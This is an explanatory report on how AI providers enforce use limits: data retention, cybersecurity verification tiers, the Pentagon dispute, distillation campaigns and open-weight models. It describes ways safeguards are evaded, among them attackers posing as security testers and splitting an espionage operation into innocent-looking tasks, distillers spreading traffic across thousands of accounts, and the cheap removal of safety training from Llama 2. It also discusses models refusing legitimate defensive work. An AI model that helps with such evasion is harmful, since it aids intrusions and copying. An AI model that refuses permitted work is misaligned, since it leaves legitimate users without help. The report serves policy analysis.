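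Anthropic has restricted zero retention for its most capable models. Since June 2026, it has kept requests to these models and their answers for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can temporarily opt out for their own internal applications, but Anthropic still screens their traffic as it arrives. Customers' existing terms continue to apply to its other models.

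Cloud marketplaces split the evidence of how a model is used between companies. When a business uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company will often hold the contract and billing records while Anthropic runs the safety checks. Anthropic's 30-day rule also applies on these platforms, but only to the covered models.

A provider cannot easily see who uses the products built on its model. A software firm may serve thousands of employers through one account, and the provider may see only requests from that firm. The provider may learn from the firm's standing instructions to the model that the product ranks job applicants, which a recruiter typing into a chat window might not disclose, but it would not learn which employers use the rankings to reject people. If the provider finds one employer breaking the rules, it may have to ask the firm to act, because closing the firm's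 account would cut off all the other employers.

A government can also run a model on a classified or private network with no outside connection. The provider then learns only what the customer chooses to report. Anthropic's policy allows it to adapt its restrictions for some government customers, so an outsider can't assume that the public rules apply to those customers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use their own copies.

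### Who should hold the records?

A provider needs stored conversations to look for patterns over time, but customers have good reasons not to let it keep them. The records may contain lawyers' advice, patients' details, unpublished financial results or the CVs of the job applicants whom the high-risk rules protect. Governments and police can also request data that a provider holds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that Anthropic's rule overrode businesses' existing zero-retention agreements.

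Anthropic argued that it needed the records to detect the most serious attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic predicted the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also expected to lose business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced a different approach in August 2026.

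OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. Either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated software looks across them for patterns that suggest misuse. When it finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the suspected misuse but does not see the conversations. The customer receives the full alert and can share more with OpenAI, for example in an appeal.

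Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic's software sends its flags directly to them, so no Anthropic employee has to read either. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design, though Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that they were a self-selected group of large buyers.

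Both designs address much of the privacy objection, because a provider can search for patterns without its staff reading the content. But they make it harder for the provider to correct mistakes. A reviewer who sees only "biology, high severity" cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a weapons maker and has to rely on whatever the customer agrees to share. OpenAI has kept an exception for severe risks. After notifying a customer in writing, it can withdraw zero retention for particular models and let its staff read flagged content.

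Customer-held records work best when the customer is the victim. A bank has good reason to investigate a stolen password or an employee who is writing malware, but a company that is itself breaking the rules does not, and an alert may prompt it to hide its conduct more carefully. Anthropic's system looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for stolen credentials. Its announcement does not mention looking for employers that let a model reject applicants without human review, and in those cases the alert would go to the employer.

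## What is a customer's promise about use worth?

A provider usually can't see whether a security tester has permission to break into a server, but it can ask the customer to sign a statement about such facts. This statement, called an attestation, covers who the customer is, what it will do and what safeguards it has. OpenAI and Anthropic both require one from customers who want their models' help with advanced cybersecurity work, because an intruder can use the same code that a tester uses to show a bank its weak point. How much a provider can rely on the statement depends on which answers it checks and what the customer would lose by lying.

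### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI's programme, launched as Trusted Access for Cyber and now called Daybreak, reduces refusals for approved customers. Applicants describe their organisation and planned use on a form, and their answers become part of the contract. The *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, as it stood in August 2026, contains the main terms.

The customer warrants that its answers are "true and correct in all respects". The person who signs states only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks. A mistake can therefore put the company in breach even if the signer did nothing wrong. The customer must also report material changes in writing. Giving a false answer or failing to report a material change is a material breach.

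OpenAI grants access only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by the customer's own staff. The contract forbids stealing credentials, attacking live systems without permission and helping sanctioned organisations, among other things. Without OpenAI's written consent, the customer may not share its login details or sell access to what the model can do. If the customer suspects that anyone has used its access for an unapproved purpose, it must tell OpenAI immediately.

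OpenAI can demand more documents, suspend access without a refund or sue. The customer also promises to cover OpenAI's costs if the customer's breach of these terms leads a third party to claim damages. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply to this indemnity, though government bodies that cannot legally give one are exempt. A large bank has good reason to fear an unlimited indemnity, but a two-person firm with few assets has much less, and an intruder using a stolen identity has almost none.

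### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides approved customers into three tiers, with stricter conditions for more dangerous work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported weaknesses | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
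| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls the organisation attests to | Multi-factor login, software access keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
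| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys.

All applicants must prove their identity and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm also needs one professional credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a recent client reference or redacted report. A company's own testing team must show evidence of a security programme and of the team's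 skill, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

Approval covers only the customer's own code, products and systems, plus independent research under a bug bounty programme's rules. A firm that wants to use its access for clients must apply again for each service or product, and a company officer must sign off. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, provided customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its access.

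OpenAI's programme is also for internal use, with an exception for approved partners. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco, which can use the models in their own security services and products. The partners keep control of the models and do not pass access to their clients.

### How these promises compare with an export form

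Both schemes ask for much the same information as the end-user statement that BIS recommends for AI chips.

| Term | Export end-user statement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | End user's name, installation address and parent company's headquarters | Organisation, contact person and approved accounts | Legal name, address and registration number, plus a named team for some applicants |
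| Use | What the goods are for | Defensive, authorised work by the customer's own staff | Security work within the approved tier |
| Changes | A new use or user may need a licence | Customer must report material changes | Each new client service or product needs approval |
| Resale | Buyer declares it and passes its duties on to its own customers | Forbidden without written consent | Forbidden without separate approval |
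| False answer | Possible breach of export law | Material breach of contract | Possible loss of access |

The biggest difference is in the last row. False statements in the McDonnell Douglas case led to a felony charge. Export law gives officials a direct interest in whether the paperwork is true, while the AI forms are private contracts. A lie on one might be fraud in some circumstances, and breaking into someone else's computer is a crime whatever the form says. But a tester who invents a certificate to gain access and tests only their own systems may have broken no law.

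On the other hand, an AI provider that discovers a lie can cut the customer off without going to court. Smugglers have often exploited resale, and the AI contracts restrict it more tightly than an export form does.

### What the companies check

Identity gets the most scrutiny. OpenAI checks individual applicants' government ID and other signals, such as device security, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic may ask applicants for a live selfie. It prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry or certification directory, and a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

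Software enforces some of the other conditions. On Anthropic's developer platform, a customer that exceeds the user limit for either of the two higher tiers loses special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. The platform also checks how long access keys last before it turns on Defense Access. OpenAI requires individuals to log in with a physical security key and verifies the key's model when they register it.

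The companies take more of the customer's conduct on trust. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they carry out background checks and control their staff's devices, but its published instructions do not require documents to prove either. Permission to test is also taken on trust. A certificate shows that a person knows how to break into a server, but not that the server's owner has agreed to it.

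This is a serious gap because permission often separates a legal test from a crime, and attackers have already posed as security testers to get help from models. A provider could require a signed letter from the system's owner before each test. But a large testing firm may have hundreds of clients, many of whom want their weaknesses kept confidential, and the provider would have to confirm that each letter was genuine. Both companies instead monitor customers after approval. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its application checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

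### When employers decide whether the law applies to them

Security testers have to satisfy the provider before they get access, but New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, leaves much more to the user. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions have had to get an independent audit of the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants.

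The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or can override a human's conclusion. Employers decide themselves whether their tool meets this definition. A company that believes its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

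For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent). The investigators could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, used no such tool or had decided that theirs was exempt, so these figures do not give the violation rate.

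The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above it. This may be because the tools are fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion could also explain it, since a company with a bad result has a reason to decide it is exempt.

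The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement of the law in 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. Applicants would also struggle to complain because someone rejected by an undisclosed tool may never learn that it exists.

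A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones can reach $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a long breach could become expensive, but only if somebody discovers it. Providers that ask employers to promise human review of a model's rankings should expect similar problems. If they don't check that the review happens, an employer that skips it has little to fear.

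### The customer that refused the conditions

The US Department of Defense has used Anthropic's Claude Gov models since March 2025. The contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the models. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the system could not block anything.

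In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree or be labelled a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide its models without the restrictions.

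Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that the company was a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend one of the designations while it heard the case. In its order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the court said that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, welcomed the decision. He argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

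On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and violated the procurement law behind the other designation. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

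The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On that date, the request was still pending and the September ruling remained in force.

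Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept its terms. The department is free to choose its AI supplier, as the California court noted, and can switch to one with less demanding terms. A refusal still matters to a company that does not want its own model used for a prohibited purpose, and it may delay a customer that depends on that model.

The dispute also suggests that the promise had some value. If the Pentagon had been willing to sign the restrictions and then ignore them, it would have had little reason to spend months trying to remove them. It may have objected on principle to a supplier limiting military decisions, or expected its own lawyers and officers to enforce whatever it signed. A signed promise probably constrains an organisation with lawyers and internal rules more than it constrains a criminal.

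But Anthropic could not confirm that the Pentagon kept its promise. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military's targeting system, Maven, reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, which would put the strike outside the ban on autonomous warfare. Anthropic would have to rely on the military's own account of whether a human did so in this case.

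### The cost to honest customers

A security team investigating a break-in can't wait two weeks to be verified for Red Team Access, although Anthropic gives applicants a lower tier in the meantime if they qualify for it. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Verification mistakes can be hard to correct. OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of a technical fault in its verification process, then asked them to reapply without guaranteeing approval. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant describes passing the identity check but being refused. In another, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, an existing member reports the same problem after changing accounts. Two posts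 can't show how common such errors are, and neither company publishes its rejection rate.

Approval doesn't end refusals either. Anthropic warns that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across leading models.

The requirements favour established organisations. A firm founded six months ago, or a consultant working alone, may be excellent at finding flaws but still not qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. OpenAI does not accept individual applications for its higher tier, Daybreak Red, and individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Researchers in some regions cannot join at all. Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government could also deter a foreign power company that does not want to disclose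 its weaknesses to that government.

OpenAI has tried to help smaller defenders. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists early participants including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Nvidia. OpenAI also commits $10 million in credits through a grant programme, with the first grants going to smaller security companies. The credits pay for use of the model but do not help a researcher who cannot pass verification.

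The gain can be large for those who qualify. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Individuals limited to Blue therefore gained almost nothing on these requests, but Blue is meant for more routine defensive work that the test does not measure.

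The extra help can matter in practice. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and reported them to Google. The technical chief of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not completed in weeks. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it may not be typical. A dishonest customer who passes verification gets the same 95 per cent completion rate as an honest one.

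The Red tier would be hard to justify if OpenAI admitted anyone who signed a promise about how they would use it. Without the tier, however, the model would refuse almost all advanced requests from honest testers, while criminals could look for other tools. Approved partners help some of the small organisations that are excluded, since a hospital that could never qualify can hire one to test its systems, but they do little for an independent researcher abroad who wants to do the testing rather than hire someone for it.

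## How do users evade limits on use?

Screening and verification depend on a few facts about a customer, such as who it is, where it is, what it wants and how much it uses. A customer that plans to break the rules can hide any of these facts, or tell the truth at first and change its conduct after approval. Most of these methods have close counterparts in trade.

| What the user hides | With a hosted model | In trade |
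|---|---|---|
| Identity | The user opens accounts under false names or takes over a real customer's access | A front company, such as the one that bought Cadence's tools for a Chinese military university |
| Location | A reseller in a permitted country passes on requests from a prohibited one | A distributor in a third country, the main route for controlled goods to Russia after 2022 |
| Purpose | An intruder claims to be testing a client's security | A false end-use statement, such as CATIC's plan for a machining centre |
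| Scale | Thousands of accounts each send a small part of the traffic | A buyer splits one large order among many sellers |
| A later change of use | Answers from an ordinary conversation become training data for a rival model | Diversion of goods after a lawful delivery |

A stolen access key (the code that connects a customer's software to its account) hides a user's identity better than a front company does, because the account belongs to a real business with an honest history. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist who attacked European parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A know-your-customer check would not have helped, since the customers were genuine. Anthropic requires approved security testers to replace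 their keys weekly, which might have ended the three-week misuse sooner, unless the thieves could still steal the new key.

Users usually hide their location by going through resellers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so proxy services known as "transfer stations" open accounts that appear to be elsewhere and resell access. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), these services charge a fraction of the official price. Smuggled chips, by contrast, sell in China for more than manufacturers charge. The discount on AI access suggests that the regional ban costs users much less than the chip controls do.

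Some resellers can offer discounts partly because they pay with stolen cards or use stolen keys. Some also save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap Claude access, supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details.

Sometimes end users do not know whose model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. The customer thought the model was Kimi, so even an honest end-user statement would have named the wrong model.

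A false purpose can also go undetected across thousands of conversations. One operation used Claude to play invented people on dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks to users who believed they were talking to real matches. Its standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. The operators used other companies' models for images and short suggested replies, so no provider handled the whole scheme.

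### Espionage presented as security testing

The best-documented case of users giving a false purpose is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group that it believes is backed by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

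The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into smaller technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

The sustained activity eventually led to the operation's detection, but the cover story had worked long enough for the campaign to start. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It also alerted the authorities and later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

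Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. More capable models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

The case shows the same weakness as the McDonnell Douglas sale. The harmful work closely resembled permitted work, and the difference was a fact outside the transaction, in this case whether the target had given permission. Under Anthropic's verification programme, a user's claims in the conversation are no longer supposed to be enough for such work, although the company still takes the target's permission largely on trust.

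### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models.

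OpenAI's and Anthropic's customer contracts include an end-use rule that restricts using outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions. A student may ask Claude to explain each step of a proof, but a rival company may not make the same request to collect the explanation as training data without permission.

Providers look for patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is ordinary on its own but becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

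In that February report, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. In September, it described campaigns by seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
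| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought conversations with Claude from data vendors. People had used Claude through other companies' apps and routing services, which logged and sold the conversations. Screening SenseTime's own accounts could not have exposed those purchases.

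The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Anthropic may have become better at finding campaigns, so the increase doesn't show how much distillation grew.

When a huge campaign divides its traffic among many accounts, each account looks fairly normal. The February total averages about 670 exchanges per account. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 a day for each account. An honest business running an automated coding tool could match that rate of about one exchange every 100 seconds. The accounts become suspicious when a provider notices that they share payment methods, timing or phrasing.

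When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool and continued its campaign. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same proxy networks. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

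### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The models the companies copied from included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

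According to the agencies, the companies used transfer stations to get round regional bans. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which cut their costs. They spread requests over several providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries so that none of them would see the full volume, and when a provider blocked one route, they switched automatically to another.

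The agencies recommended that providers look for abnormal accounts, prompts and traffic, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the copied material is less useful. They also recommended that providers share information with other model providers, cloud companies and intermediaries to find campaigns spread among them.

The warning signs work much like the red flags that BIS gives exporters, and some of those CyberInsider lists have clear equivalents in BIS's guidance.

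| Warning sign for an AI provider | Similar red flag for an exporter |
|---|---|
| A consumer subscription carries as much traffic as a large business | A small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers |
| A new account reaches its usage limit immediately | A customer's orders for advanced chips rise sharply after controls begin |
| An intermediary removes details about the user | The seller cannot find out where the buyer will install the chips |
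| An account is active day and night, or from many network addresses | Little equivalent, because sellers rarely see goods in use |

BIS's signs mostly concern the buyer and the order, so a seller can spot them before shipping, whereas most of the agencies' signs appear only after the provider has started answering requests. The provider then has better evidence, because it can compare a customer's actual use with its stated use, but the customer already has some of the answers.

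Ignoring a red flag can count legally against an exporter as evidence of knowledge, but the agencies' advice to AI providers is only a recommendation.

BIS tells a worried seller to question the customer. The agencies instead suggest that an AI provider quietly give a suspected distiller worse answers, because a distiller that learned of the change could switch to another route. An honest customer who is wrongly suspected therefore gets no chance to explain. SecureWorld points out that a large business or a company running benchmarks may look like a distiller, and that honest heavy users may now wonder whether their answers are being degraded. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but providers would first have to recognise which users are researchers or evaluators.

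Secrecy may not work well against the intended targets either. The agencies report that distillers already test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers asking about a contract or a piece of code have less reason to run such tests, so if a provider degrades their answers by mistake, they may be slower to notice than distillers.

Anthropic has a procedure closer to BIS's. When the company sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. The request lets honest customers show that the suspicion is mistaken, though it also alerts dishonest ones that they are under suspicion.

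### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry called the US accusations groundless. It said distillation "is a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones (Associated Press, 2026). It also accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly in AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* quotes a spokesperson who called distillation essentially neutral. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

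The ministry is right about the technique. The US agencies call distillation legitimate and useful, and Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Reuters notes that the practice is not illegal. The dispute is over whether the companies had permission and whether they used false accounts to get access. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* says that Beijing's reply did not address the claims about individual companies or about how they routed their requests.

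In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce had gone further and denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models at all. This denial is hard to reconcile with the papers Reuters found. In one, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers describe using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models, though the paper does not show that anyone used fake accounts.

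The accusers' evidence has weaknesses too. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported chip controls, which it argues the attacks help justify. It attributed the campaigns using evidence that outsiders cannot easily check: network addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other companies. The agencies say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction. Some of the agencies' dates also look wrong. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025.

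It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Sharing information between providers

Users can evade a provider's limits by splitting their requests among several providers, because each provider can judge only the traffic it receives. Suppose that four providers each investigate any customer that sends more than 10,000 similar requests a day. A distiller that wants 32,000 answers can send 8,000 requests to each provider without triggering an investigation. If the providers combined their records and recognised the accounts as one customer, they would see all 32,000 requests, more than three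 times the limit.

Export officials at BIS have an advantage over AI providers because they can search shipping records from many sellers. Providers have no comparable shared record of requests, and much of what they would need to share is sensitive. A list of suspicious payment cards or network addresses reveals less about customers than their conversations do, but it can still implicate an innocent business if a thief has used its API key.

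AI companies already share some information. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and other companies helped it confirm some of the February attributions. It also told other providers about the dating-app operation. In April 2026, the White House said it would share intelligence with US AI companies and work on best practices, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

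The September advisory called for broader sharing but did not settle who would organise it or what legal protection companies would have. SecureWorld finds no established mechanism for competing laboratories to exchange information on the scale the agencies want. A provider may also hesitate to tell competitors about its customers, its weaknesses or the methods it uses to detect misuse.

### How late detection comes

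Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so investigators could watch the process from data collection to launch. The campaign still produced more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In the Alibaba case, the copied answers helped train three versions of Qwen. Closing an account stops further requests, but Anthropic cannot take back answers a rival has already saved, just as BIS could not recover Cadence's tools by fining the company years later. The delays are much shorter than in export cases, but even a short delay can do harm because a company can collect millions of answers in a few days.

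Attribution has been fairly successful. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But Anthropic lacks an effective penalty. A company in China that cannot openly buy Claude loses little when Anthropic bans its fraudulent accounts, as long as resellers can supply more.

In at least one case, stronger safeguards led users to switch models. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5 but gave up when the model's protections degraded the results. Its employees then continued the work with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

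Some prohibited uses come to light without a provider's published screening. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train systems for China's defence. The researchers had described this use publicly. It is closer to a traditional export violation than copying a rival's coding skills is.

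Detected campaigns are probably unrepresentative of evasion as a whole, because large ones are easier to find. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers, which one ordinary business account could collect in a week if it worked at the same rate as Alibaba's accounts. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it caught had collected. A careful developer that wanted one narrow skill might therefore stay well below the volume that attracts attention.

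## Who can enforce use limits when the weights are public?

A provider that hosts a model receives every user's requests, even from those who evade its limits. When the model's weights (the numbers a developer sets during training) are public, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. The provider then has no requests to screen or accounts to close, and it cannot recall or update the copies.

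A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but users can remove them. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Use limits are easier to enforce on a pump, because its maker knows the first buyer and the buyer cannot copy it for free.

Even when the weights are public, the developer can still limit use through licence terms, websites can refuse to host the files, and data centres can refuse to rent out computers. Authorities can also punish the end user.

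### What a licence can do

Some model licences contain end-use rules. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2 banned military, warfare and espionage uses. If a user broke the policy, Meta could terminate their licence, and they then had to delete the model. The licence for BLOOM, which the research group BigScience released in 2022, also requires anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to impose the same restrictions on the next user. BIS suggests that chip buyers make a similar promise to bind their own customers. Other developers allow any use, as DeepSeek did when it released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025.

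The legal basis for these restrictions is uncertain. US copyright protects only works with a human author, and a training program produces the weights automatically, so a court might decide that copyright does not cover them. The licence would then be only a contract, and someone who got the model from a third party without agreeing to any terms could argue that the contract does not bind them.

### Llama and the Chinese military

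In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers tied to China's military had built a tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the People's Liberation Army's main research body, the Academy of Military Science. The researchers had adapted the model for military dialogue and question-answering, to process intelligence and support operational decisions. A separate paper, by two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming.

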